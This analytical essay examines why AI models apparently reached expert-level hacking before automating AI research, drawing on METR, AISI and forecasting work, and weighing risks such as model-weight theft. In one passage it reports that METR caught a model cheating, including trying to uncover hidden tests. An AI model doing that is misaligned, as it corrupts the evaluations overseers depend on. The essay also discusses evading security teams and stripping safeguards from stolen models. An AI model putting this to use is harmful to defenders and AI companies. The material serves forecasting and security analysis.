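Another readily available substitute is other scientists' opinion, as measured by citations. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), researchers trained a model to predict which of two papers from the same field and year had received significantly more citations, then used its predictions to reward another model for proposing promising ideas. Citation records are free and plentiful, but they partly reflect fashion, and the predictor was given only titles and abstracts. A model trained this way might learn to propose ideas that attract attention, whether or not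 they are right.

### Some research is cheap to score

One objection to this explanation is that parts of AI research are nearly as easy to score as hacking. A program can time another program to see whether it runs faster, or measure how well a small model predicts text. If easy scoring matters so much, AI should be good at these parts of research.

To a large extent it is. The best public models that METR tested in November had time horizons of about a day on tasks with checkable answers, but none of them designed an AI evaluation that METR's staff thought good enough to use. Toner and colleagues' ranking of research tasks puts engineering first and strategy last, which is roughly the order from easiest to hardest to score. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat research as a single ability, but if the explanation is right, progress within research should be uneven in this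 way.

There may be a similar pattern within hacking. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but barely better at avoiding detection. A program can easily check whether a model broke in, but checking whether a good security team would have noticed requires a realistic imitation of that team. These results fit the pattern, but one company's comparison of two models is thin evidence.

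Other results fit this explanation less well. OpenAI's agents failed at most complex coding tasks for running finished models, even though speed is easy to measure. Those tasks may have had other requirements that were hard to test, or they may have been difficult. Either way, a model won't necessarily learn to reach a goal just because the goal is easy to measure.

The cost gap may also shrink. In Wang and colleagues' study, a language model ranked new experiments more accurately when it was given the records of past ones. The average correlation between predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, rose from 0.51 to 0.77. However, it reached only 0.62 for reinforcement learning on code, where the model had just 34 past results to learn from. These were the most expensive experiments, so predictions may be least reliable where they would save the most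 money.

Some research tasks may also seem impossible to train on only because current models never succeed at them. Normann and colleagues began with imitation because reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if the model occasionally gets it right. As models improve, they may start to earn occasional rewards on research tasks that they now always fail.

### Direct training or a by-product?

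If hacking skill comes mainly from direct training, models should improve most on the kinds of attack they practised, and a small specialist model could match a much larger general model on those attacks. If it is mainly a by-product of coding skill, general models should get better at hacking as they get better at coding, even on kinds of attack they never practised.

AISI estimated that time horizons for hacking and software tasks were doubling at about the same rate, which fits the by-product explanation. But this evidence is weak, because developers could have produced the same pattern by training models on both kinds of task at once.

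The scores in *MiMo-V2.6* are more useful. Pro, the larger of Xiaomi's two main models, has about three times as many parameters as Flash. Xiaomi trained both to trigger known flaws, the skill the benchmark CyberGym tests. ExploitGym and ExploitBench also require a model to turn a flaw into a working attack.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6 Flash | 95.1 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
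| MiMo-V2.6 Pro | 94.0 | 17.8 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 22.1 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 30.3 | 78.5 |

The smaller model did as well as the larger one at the skill they had both practised, as we would expect from direct training. It fell far behind on the two harder tests, which suggests that general ability matters more once a task goes beyond the training. Xiaomi's previous Pro model scored 40.0 on CyberGym and the new one scored 94.0, but we can't tell how much of that gain came from hacking practice, because Xiaomi changed much else between the two versions.

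Normann and colleagues found a similar limit when they left one family of weaknesses out of training. Their model succeeded in only 2 of 10 attempts on that family within 20 rounds, but in every attempt on the families it had practised. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4, a general model with 31 billion parameters, succeeded in all ten attempts on the omitted family without the special training. The researchers suspect that their small model lacked background knowledge that a larger model picks up when it first learns to predict text.

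Together, these results suggest that direct training is very effective for familiar kinds of attack and that general ability helps more with unfamiliar ones. Expert-level hacking depends heavily on unfamiliar attacks, so the by-product explanation probably accounts for more of the best models' hacking ability. However, it does not explain why hacking came first, because general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy should help with research too.

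Rewards from automatic tests helped hacking more than research, most likely because hacking is much closer to programming. Both hacking and programming involve reading code, running programs and working out why they fail, and developers can train those skills with tests that are easy to run. Coding made up 68% of the tasks in Xiaomi's reinforcement learning and hacking only 4%. A model could therefore get most of its hacking skill from these rewards without practising much hacking. Research judgement has less in common with programming tasks, so it would benefit less from them.

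If this is right, a developer could not keep a model from learning to hack just by leaving security exercises out of its training. Xiaomi came close to testing the idea when it made separate coding and hacking versions of its 9-billion-parameter model from the same starting point, but it reported each version's scores only on tests from its own field. Running the coding version on the hacking test would show how much hacking skill a model gains from learning to program.

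## Why can AI hack without a researcher's judgement?

Easy checks also help a model after training. A model that can check whether its latest attempt worked can discard failures and keep trying, so it can reach its goal even if many of its decisions are poor. This is possible far more often when searching for software flaws than when testing research ideas.

Ryan Greenblatt made a detailed version of this argument in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering). He estimated that the best public models had a 50% time horizon about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of four, and thought well over 100 was plausible.

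METR estimated that the best public model at the time had a horizon of about 12 hours. Twenty times that is 240 hours, or six 40-hour weeks, and a hundred times is about seven months. These figures are rough, because METR's estimate was itself very uncertain and Greenblatt relied partly on personal trials whose exact tasks he kept private. He also thought the horizon for 90% success was much shorter.

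### How a model corrects its own mistakes

On such a task, the model writes a set of tests, then works on the program until it passes them. A bad decision makes a test fail, so the model can go back and correct it. The tests can be wrong too, but several models can write them separately, or one model can improve them as it goes.

Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that would each take a person between 3 and 30 years. The AI system made what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful progress on them. It often chose poor priorities, tended to declare the work finished too early, and wrote low-quality code. But these mistakes were rarely fatal, because the system kept working and repaired much of the damage. Greenblatt expects the method to work less well on software that is hard to build piece by piece, such as programs that rely on complicated algorithms.

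The model itself has to be able to check its work. If only the developer can check the answer, the task can still provide training rewards, but the model can't use the check to correct itself as it works. Greenblatt's impression was that losing the ability to check their own work hurts models' performance much more than the further loss of an easy check for training. If that is right, how easily models can check their work as they go explains more of AI's uneven abilities than how easily developers can reward them in training.

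This could also help explain why METR's tasks give much shorter horizons even though a program can score them. METR hides the tests from the model on at least some tasks, whereas a hacker's check is seldom hidden. A model testing an exploit on its own copy of a program can see whether it has gained control. Models may still cheat when tests are hidden. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to uncover hidden tests, than by any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

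### Which parts of AI research are cheap to check

Greenblatt also considered which parts of AI research a model could do this way.

| Research work | Can the model check it cheaply? |
|---|---|
| Writing a faster version of an experiment from an exact description | Yes, by comparing it on a small scale with a slower version known to be correct |
| Building well-specified internal tools | Yes |
| Trying out different prompts or supporting software for a model | Yes, if a good, cheap benchmark exists |
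| Building training exercises or collecting data | Perhaps, but a flawed exercise can be hard to spot |
| Speeding up a full-scale training run | Often not, because the check is itself an expensive experiment |
| Choosing ideas, designing experiments and interpreting results | Usually not, because this takes judgement |

Most research at AI companies falls in the lower half of the table, so Greenblatt expected even very high performance on the upper half to speed up research only moderately before something else limited it.

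Being able to check its work easily may not be enough for an AI to do a task well. Greenblatt gave the same AI system a research task that was easy to check but involved improving something people had already optimised well. The system made between a few days' and just over a week's progress, compared with months' progress on the software projects. It was bad at finding good ideas, choosing among them and deciding how long to spend on each. It mostly made small adjustments, and it wasted time waiting for experiments to finish. This was a single task, chosen to be hard, but it shows that a model also needs to come up with attempts that are worth checking.

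Models seem to know many approaches to hacking. Greenblatt also ran the system on fairly hardened targets and, though he didn't publish the results, judged AI to be quite good at hacking on its own. He partly credited how much models know about the field. A model that knows many kinds of flaw can try known approaches on unfamiliar software. Knowledge and easy checking are therefore complementary explanations, and Greenblatt's trials don't show how much each contributes.

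### Search with a reliable check

A little arithmetic shows how far repeated attempts can make up for poor judgement. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success, and 300 attempts give a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The model needs only a check that detects success and a budget for 300 attempts, because it doesn't have to predict which attempt will work.

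Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model tends to repeat the same mistake on the same problem. Suppose a model can never break into 90% of programs, but breaks into each of the other 10% on one attempt in ten. Its average success rate is still 1%, yet 300 attempts on one randomly chosen program have only about a 10% chance of breaking in. An attacker who would accept any program can make one attempt on each of 300 programs, which brings the chance back to 95%. An attacker who needs to get into one particular program can't do this, though searching different parts of that program may help.

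### Dividing the search among many workers

A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested another reason for the very long horizons. Some projects would take one person months but consist of small pieces that many people could do separately. Someone copying an existing program can pick one failed test, look at how the original behaves and fix that problem, while knowing little about the rest of the project. Similarly, different people can search for vulnerabilities in different places, then concentrate on the most promising leads.

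The commenter proposed a different measure for such work, in which each member of a large team works on the project for a limited time and then leaves. The horizon is the shortest limit that still lets the team finish. By this measure, AI's horizon on Greenblatt's tasks might be a few days or a week rather than months or a year. The commenter also thought that, for the longest tasks, being easy to divide mattered more than developers' ability to train on them.

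Greenblatt agreed that a horizon of a few days was reasonably likely on this measure, but said the shorter figure could have a larger practical effect. A company can run many copies of a model, and the copies are good at continuing each other's work from clear notes. An AI that could match a team whose members each stay for a week might speed up AI research a lot, and would matter much more than an AI with an ordinary one-week horizon.

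Long horizons on searches for flaws may only reflect how easily the work splits into separate parts, rather than an ability to hold a complicated plan together for months. Moving through a network is harder to split up because each step depends on access gained in earlier ones, so AISI's Zero Energy results are better evidence of sustained work. But the median successful run there took less than two days, even for the slower model, while some real campaigns last months.

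AI research is harder to divide among many copies of a model than a search for flaws is. The copies can write code for separate experiments, but the experiments have to share the same limited supply of chips, and the choice of what to try next may depend on all the earlier results.

### Search with an imperfect judge

Repeated attempts are much less useful without a reliable check. Suppose one research idea in a hundred is good, and a judge, human or AI, accepts 90% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones. Out of 10,000 ideas, the judge accepts 90 of the 100 good ones and 495 of the 9,900 bad ones, so about 15% of the 585 accepted ideas are good. Generating more ideas doesn't raise this share, because the numbers of good and bad ideas accepted grow in proportion.

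The table shows how the share changes with the quality of the ideas and of the judge. In every case, the judge accepts 90% of the good ideas.

| | Judge accepts 5% of bad ideas | Judge accepts 1% | Judge accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 idea in 100 is good** | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| **1 idea in 10 is good** | 67% | 91% | 99% |

Good judgement therefore helps a researcher both propose fewer bad ideas and accept fewer of them. A second opinion can help too. If two judges like the one in the first example made independent mistakes, 77% of the ideas they both accepted would be good. Asking the same model twice would help much less, since it would probably repeat many of its mistakes.

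Even a poor judge can save money if experiments are used to check the ideas it accepts. Testing an idea on a small language model costs about $630, based on Lin and colleagues' calculation. If one idea in a hundred is good, testing everything costs about $63,000 per good idea found. Testing only the ideas that the first judge accepts cuts this to about $4,100, assuming that the judge costs nothing and the experiment is always right. This works well when experiments are cheap, but a company that can afford only five full-scale training experiments, and picks them from the judge's accepted ideas, should expect fewer than one to test a good idea.

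Today's AI judges are probably worse than the one in this example. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Anthropic's model Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The estimated agreement for other human researchers was 77%. The invented judge would pick a good idea over a bad one about 92% of the time if it chose at random when it accepted both or neither.

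The comparison is loose, because *TASTE* measures agreement with people, not whether a proposal would have worked. It also has only 92 pairs, so the model's score could be off by about ten percentage points. Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only the judgements they felt strongly about, but still estimated that another researcher would disagree nearly a quarter of the time. Human researchers are imperfect judges too, which is one reason they run experiments.

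### METR's tests of judgement

In June 2026, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to use and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. The same model produced both results, so a difference between models can't explain the contrast.

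METR has since tested judgement more directly. Its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, summarised in METR (2026), included a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. In the November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and no model produced anything METR's staff could use on the evaluation-design task.

This last task resembles an ordinary part of a researcher's job. Whoever designs an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring, guess how models might get a good score for the wrong reason, and predict whether anyone will learn something new from the result. A program can check that the evaluation runs, but that is a small part of what makes it good. If the only way to find out whether a design is good is to ask METR's staff, a model can't try 300 designs and keep the best one.

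The models are also improving rapidly. Newsroom America reports that a year earlier METR had rated models' designs "clearly below the bar", while it now rates those of the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". Yet designs rated above the bar were still not useful, so METR's bar may be lower than the standard for actual use. METR also has only a few tasks of this kind, which, according to Faisal, makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. Models may eventually acquire a researcher's judgement, but their improvement may not continue at the past year's pace.

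Greenblatt thought in the spring that models' judgement was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to work on their own. His tentative explanation was that judgement in one field doesn't transfer well to others, so when developers can't train it directly, it depends mostly on the first stage of training, where progress is perhaps two to three times slower than overall AI progress.

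Some kinds of research judgement may improve faster than others. In *AI Takeoff*, the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026) separates predicting whether a small experiment's result will hold at full scale from judging whether the thing measured matters. Researchers eventually learn whether a result held up, so models can learn the first skill from that feedback, but a model could raise a benchmark score for years without anyone being sure that it was the right score to raise. ronbodkin assumes that the second skill improves at one-sixth the rate of the first. In the resulting model of AI progress, AI that outperforms the best human experts arrives about 20 months later than if both skills improved equally fast. The timing could therefore depend heavily on a skill that hardly anyone has measured.

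### When failed attempts are costly

Hacking also becomes harder when failures have consequences. A model looking for flaws in its own copy of a program can fail thousands of times without anyone noticing, but on a live network every failed attempt might alert the defenders.

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 2% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack. However many attempts the model makes, its chance of succeeding before an alarm is at most one in three, because alarms are twice as likely as successes. If the chance of an alarm rises to 10% per attempt, the limit falls to about 9%. More computing power can't raise this limit, so the model has to make better attempts or attract less attention, and both take judgement about what defenders are likely to notice.

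The published tests give little evidence about this kind of judgement. Nobody was monitoring Zero Energy, so the models lost only time and tokens when they failed. Training rewards may be only part of the reason GPT-6 Astra barely improved on its predecessor in Irregular's evasion test. An attacker often can't tell whether a defender has noticed something, so a model can't easily check whether its attempts to hide have worked.

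Attackers also have to choose targets and decide what to do once inside. A spy must work out which organisation holds the information, recognise it among millions of files and decide when to leave. The models in AISI's tests didn't have to make these decisions, because AISI gave them one goal and a definite way to prove they had reached it. But a person can often make such decisions once, at the start. Criminals who only want money may not need to choose targets carefully, because they can try many organisations and continue with whichever they can break into.

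Hacking also takes some scientific judgement. Both versions of Astra designed experiments on Zero Energy that were very close to a researcher's work. But those experiments probably gave answers quickly, so a wrong hypothesis wasted little. A wrong hypothesis about training a large language model can waste weeks and a lot of computing power. The models may therefore have had enough judgement for quick experiments but not for long ones that need a lot of computing power.

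### How much judgement AI research needs

Much of AI research may not need exceptional judgement. According to Greenblatt, a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting work that doesn't depend on brilliant ideas. Engineers with mediocre judgement could speed up that progress considerably if they worked extremely fast, and models with moderately better judgement than today's might resemble them.

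Greenblatt had some success with this approach when automating small AI safety projects. The AI's poor judgement was the biggest obstacle, but he could often compensate by having it work much more thoroughly, even though many of the steps had little value. The system completed reasonably large parts of straightforward projects, each equivalent to between a day and a few weeks of unaided human work. This worked because the projects didn't need much computing power. Extra steps are affordable when each one costs a few dollars, but not when each one requires another large training run.

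A person can also supply much of the missing judgement in little time. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing instructions for the large software projects, and expected that about 15 minutes of human advice each day would help the AI a lot. Many of the AI's mistakes were obvious even to someone who knew little about the project. Researchers at OpenAI already divide their work with agents in a similar way.

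This is how AI could have roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic while still failing METR's judgement tasks. To replace the researchers, AI would also have to choose the direction of research, including which of the most expensive experiments to run.

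## Did forecasters expect this order, and how long do they think the gap will last?

The best-known attempt to put both abilities on one timeline is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over coding in March 2027 and outperforms its human researchers by September. Dean (2025) estimated how good OpenBrain's models would be at hacking over that period in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario.

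Dean's measure, the hacking horizon, is stricter than METR's time horizon. It is the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts, for no more than a team of five top professionals would cost. Dean also estimated how many top hackers a model could replace on tasks lasting a working day or about a month.

| Date | Hacking horizon | Top hackers replaced, one-day tasks | Top hackers replaced, one-month tasks | Speed-up of AI research |
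|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10 minutes | Under 1 | Under 1 | 1.05 |
| December 2025 | 50 minutes | 1 | Under 1 | 1.3 |
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 3 | Under 1 | 2 |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 15 | Under 1 | 5 |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 250 | 10 | 25 |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 100,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |

In this forecast, AI can do a day of a top hacker's work by December 2025, more than a year before it takes over coding. It can't do a month of a top hacker's work until between April and August 2027, shortly before it takes over research. So AI can carry out short attacks well before it automates research, but long campaigns and automated research arrive close together.

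Dean's later hacking figures depend on the forecast for research speed. Dean first predicted scores on Cybench, the collection of competition tasks, and converted them into horizons. A model that solved every task, including one that took the fastest team 25 hours, would get a horizon of only 5 hours, because competitors know that a solution exists and real attackers may have to try several approaches. For the period after models solve all of Cybench, Dean extended the hacking horizon using the growth in research speed. From December 2026 onwards, each tenfold rise in research speed comes with roughly a fiftyfold rise in the hacking horizon. Because the forecast assumes that the two abilities rise together, it is of little use for predicting how large the gap between them might become.

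### How the scenario has done

Dean's hacking forecasts have held up well so far. Interpolating between the forecasts for the first two Decembers after publication gives a horizon of about 67 minutes for a team of five in February 2026, or 5.6 hours of labour. GPT-5.3 Codex came out that month, and Lyptus measured its horizon at 3.1 or 10.5 hours, depending on the token budget. Top professionals probably work faster than the people Lyptus timed, so the model may have been slightly behind Dean's forecast.

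By December, AI hacking ability was probably ahead of Dean's forecast, which was that models would succeed half the time on tasks that take 25 hours of expert labour. AISI estimated that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, a much harder network, in every run. How far ahead it was is unknown because there is no estimate of how long Zero Energy would take a person.

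The research forecast also looks accurate on one measure. The scenario's speed-up counts only progress in software. On Cotra's assumptions, the acceleration that METR attributes to AI implies that Anthropic's software research was 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast by October 2026. Dean's table lists a speed-up of 2 for December. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that Anthropic is five months ahead of the scenario.

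On other measures, the scenario was too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that the scenario's quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July. Naam calculates that the scenario's 80% time horizons are more than 110 times as long as those that OpenAI and Google see on their own work. But the scenario was meant to be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, suggests reading it as an 80th-percentile case. Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year, though his median had already moved to 2028.

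### Forecasts before and after METR's findings

Greenblatt expected slower progress. His November 2025 piece for Redwood Research, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, predicted that by early 2027 AI might make research engineering about twice as fast and would usually complete tasks that take an engineer new to them a full day. Anthropic has probably already reached that speedup. Completing day-long tasks looks harder, since OpenAI's agents still finish fewer than half of two- to four-hour research tasks without help.

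In the April 2026 post on easily checked software tasks, published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt raised his probability of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. He still underestimated how much AI would speed up progress in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, whereas METR's findings imply about 1.7.

Greenblatt gave a median of about 2030 or 2031 for full automation in a later podcast, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (Patel and Greenblatt, 2026). He and Patel treat Mythos 5, which METR tested in June, as roughly the best model available, so they almost certainly spoke before METR's November report. Greenblatt might well give an earlier date now.

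The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast more. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because METR's time horizons were growing faster than expected. The automated coder is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts only slightly earlier. At that time, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, meaning one that a company would prefer to the best people working without AI.

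Three months later, after METR's report, the group's forecasters used several methods, and all of them expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
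| Extending the growth in software speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how automated its research tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

If expert-level hacking arrived in September 2026, these dates put the gap at anywhere from five months to just under two years.

The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them depend on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own data. If AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR thinks, several of the dates become later together. The February date also comes from a model that had just failed badly. In August, even its most aggressive version put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Keeping only the simulations that match the new figure makes sense if the model's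 settings were wrong, but less so if its structure was, and Lifland and colleagues could not determine which it was. Also requiring the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May gives a later date.

Others who took METR's findings seriously were more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026, gives a much later median of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI R&D, which would make the gap about six years. Its model uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and makes deliberately conservative assumptions.

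Recent history supports the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting) had greatly underestimated progress, AI experts had somewhat underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. But most of what these forecasts covered was easier to measure than research judgement, so past underestimates of benchmark scores are only modest evidence about when AI will replace a research staff.

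### Could the acceleration compound?

Cotra expects that, by default, better models will speed researchers up further, which would produce the next models sooner. If this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence, meaning AI far better than human experts, within about a year of November 2026.

The difficulty is that ideas also get harder to find. Suppose each step of progress, equal to one year at the old pace, multiplies research labour by a and makes the next step d times harder. If computing power stays fixed and research speed grows with the square root of labour, as Cotra assumes, then after each step

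new pace = old pace × √a / d

Progress speeds up if a is greater than d² and slows down if a is smaller. The table uses invented values, with d = 1.5 and progress already twice as fast as it used to be.

| Labour gained per step (a) | First step | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 6 months | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 | About 16 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 6.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 | About 26 months |

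The first step takes equally long in both cases, so a company that had just doubled its pace could not tell from that alone which case it was in.

Davidson breaks the loop into three links: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's findings persuaded Davidson that the first link is much stronger than he had thought, and the third a little stronger. A shortage of computing power for experiments would weaken the second link. Davidson argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from labour alone rules out the strictest view, that extra labour achieves almost nothing unless computing power grows equally fast. A shortage could still start to matter later. Some improvements may also work only in very large models, so researchers could not discover them without larger training runs.

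Davidson's argument covers the periods before and after full automation. He expects automated research to make AI progress two to three times faster even if the loop fades.

### The case for a longer gap

*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) challenges the evidence for the second link. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but it did not rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more compute for experiments when they become more productive. Using Greenblatt's model, Tadepalli calculates that doubling the growth rate of experiment compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

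That would still leave a factor of about 1.5 to explain out of METR's main estimate of 1.9. But the acceleration wouldn't have come from labour alone, so it would be weaker evidence that labour can keep speeding up research without more computing power.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made researchers many times faster. If output grows with roughly the square root of headcount, making everyone seven times faster has the same effect as employing 49 times as many people. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, but Tadepalli thinks its staff would disagree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that implies a speed-up of 1/√0.6, or about 1.3 times.

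This is a good reason not to take the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's emoji polls literally. It is less useful for estimating AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 already helped researchers, and people may be no better at answering hypothetical questions about losing their colleagues than at judging their own speed. OpenAI's researchers may also get less from AI than Anthropic's do.

A commenter on Greenblatt's April post suggested that AI may mostly be finishing the easy work sooner. On this view, each new level of computing power makes certain improvements possible, and today's AI helps researchers achieve them faster. An advance due in 2029 might then arrive in 2028, while one due in 2035 would still arrive in 2034 or 2035, so even a real doubling of the pace might not last. In the podcast, Patel raised a similar worry, that by 2030 AI research might depend on deep ideas, as the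 hardest mathematics does. Greenblatt thought machine learning was a shallower field, where progress depends more on good intuitions about experimental details.

Those intuitions are still a form of judgement, and slow improvement in AI's judgement seems to be the best reason to expect a longer gap. Greenblatt said that AI could already match a mediocre machine learning researcher, but that mediocre researchers add little. He expects companies to improve AI's judgement by training it on small experiments that a program can score, and he expects the skill to transfer fairly well to large experiments. If it transfers badly, AI could keep getting faster at the supporting work in a research programme without being able to run the programme.

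METR's findings at Anthropic don't settle this. Davidson points out in a revised version of his argument that the speed-up could come from more help with coding than expected or from better research ability. The AI Futures Project based its July and September dates on the assumption that research judgement has been improving along with overall progress. If most of the gain came from coding, those dates are too early.

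### What 2027 could show

Each forecast depends on an assumption that events in 2027 could undermine.

| Forecast | Gap after September 2026 | Assumption | Evidence against it in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Up to 15 months | Judgement keeps improving at the recent pace of overall progress | At the end of the year, people still choose the most expensive experiments because models choose worse |
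| Cotra: rapid progress if acceleration compounds | About a year | Better models add labour faster than ideas get harder to find | Models improve, but the pace of progress stays near twofold |
| Greenblatt: full automation around 2030 or 2031 | Four to five years | Judgement improves much more slowly than coding | Models plan large experiments as well as senior researchers do |
| METR's simpler model: over 99% automation in late 2032 | About six years | Automation continues along its existing trend | AI takes over nearly all research tasks within the year |
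| Tadepalli: no superintelligence in 2027 | No date given | Experiment compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration | The pace keeps rising while experiment compute grows at its old rate |

The evaluation-design task that Kinniment and colleagues used is an early test of the first and third rows. If a model regularly produced usable designs by the summer, that would be evidence for the shorter forecasts. Further growth in time horizons on checkable tasks would be much weaker evidence, because nearly everyone in the table already expects it. A deliberate pause would leave the 2027 forecast untested, because that forecast is conditional on nobody slowing down. Anthropic could help resolve the dispute over experiment compute without waiting for new models by publishing how much of it its researchers have used each quarter since 2024.

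## How does the order change what could go wrong?

Forecasts of the gap between expert-level hacking and automated AI research range from five months to about six years. A long gap gives criminals and governments time to acquire expert-level hacking ability, but it also gives everyone else time to learn from the attacks. If the gap is short, AI companies may hand their research over to agents that can hack, before the companies have learned how to contain them. The table compares both cases with the reverse order.

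| Case | Who gains the ability | What harm comes first | What warning society gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking first, gap of several years | AI companies and their approved users, then criminals and many governments | Large numbers of break-ins, mostly at poorly defended organisations | Years of visible attacks before AI can replace researchers |
| Hacking first, gap of about a year or less | AI companies, their approved users and the strongest states, with criminals some months behind | Theft of advanced models, or agents interfering with the companies that run them | A few incidents, with months to act on them |
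| Research first | One or a few AI companies | New abilities, including hacking, that outsiders have no time to prepare for | Possibly none outside the company |

If the gap is long, the main change is that skilled attacks become cheap. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that a shortage of skilled attackers has protected most organisations for over a decade. Sophisticated attacks took so much expert work that attackers saved them for valuable targets and used generic automated attacks on everyone else. AI agents can tailor attacks to thousands of targets, and only a few need to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price per attempt, a criminal who made $50,000 from each break-in would break even if about one in 300 attempts succeeded.

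Attackers have limits other than skill, however. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* points out that some hold back because they fear retaliation, so automating their work might not lead to many more successful attacks. That probably applies more to governments than to criminals nobody can identify or arrest.

If the gap is short, criminals would have less time to use expert-level AI hacking before AI research is automated. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A short gap would also make harm to AI companies matter more, because they would hold both the best hacking agents and the models that would soon be able to do research.

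If automated research came first, hacking would improve along with AI's other abilities, perhaps very fast. At ten times the old pace, AI would make more than four years' worth of progress in the five months AISI took to build Zero Energy. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) called this problem adaptation lag, and noted that the British and American government institutes tested models only before public release and had no way to track what companies used internally.

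AI has probably reached expert-level hacking already, but this last case could still happen with the most dangerous level of hacking. AI could replace research staff before it can beat the best human hacking teams or reliably get past a live security team.

### Stealing a model

Expert-level hacking could spread advanced AI before anyone automates research, because it makes the results of research easier to steal. A thief might want a model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model), which anyone with enough chips can run, or research secrets (the methods and code a company uses to build its next model). Dean rates companies' protection of weights and secrets on separate five-level scales.

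A thief who copies the weights gets the model's abilities without doing the research. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), this could wipe out years of a country's technological lead and intensify the race between countries. The thief could also remove the model's safeguards with a little further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but it cited research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers, which did not yet include AI.

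Stolen model weights would be worth much more once AI can do research. At present, a stolen model starts to go out of date immediately, and the thief needs skilled researchers to improve on it. Clymer and colleagues point out that a thief could use a stolen AI capable of research to build more powerful systems without first assembling a research staff.

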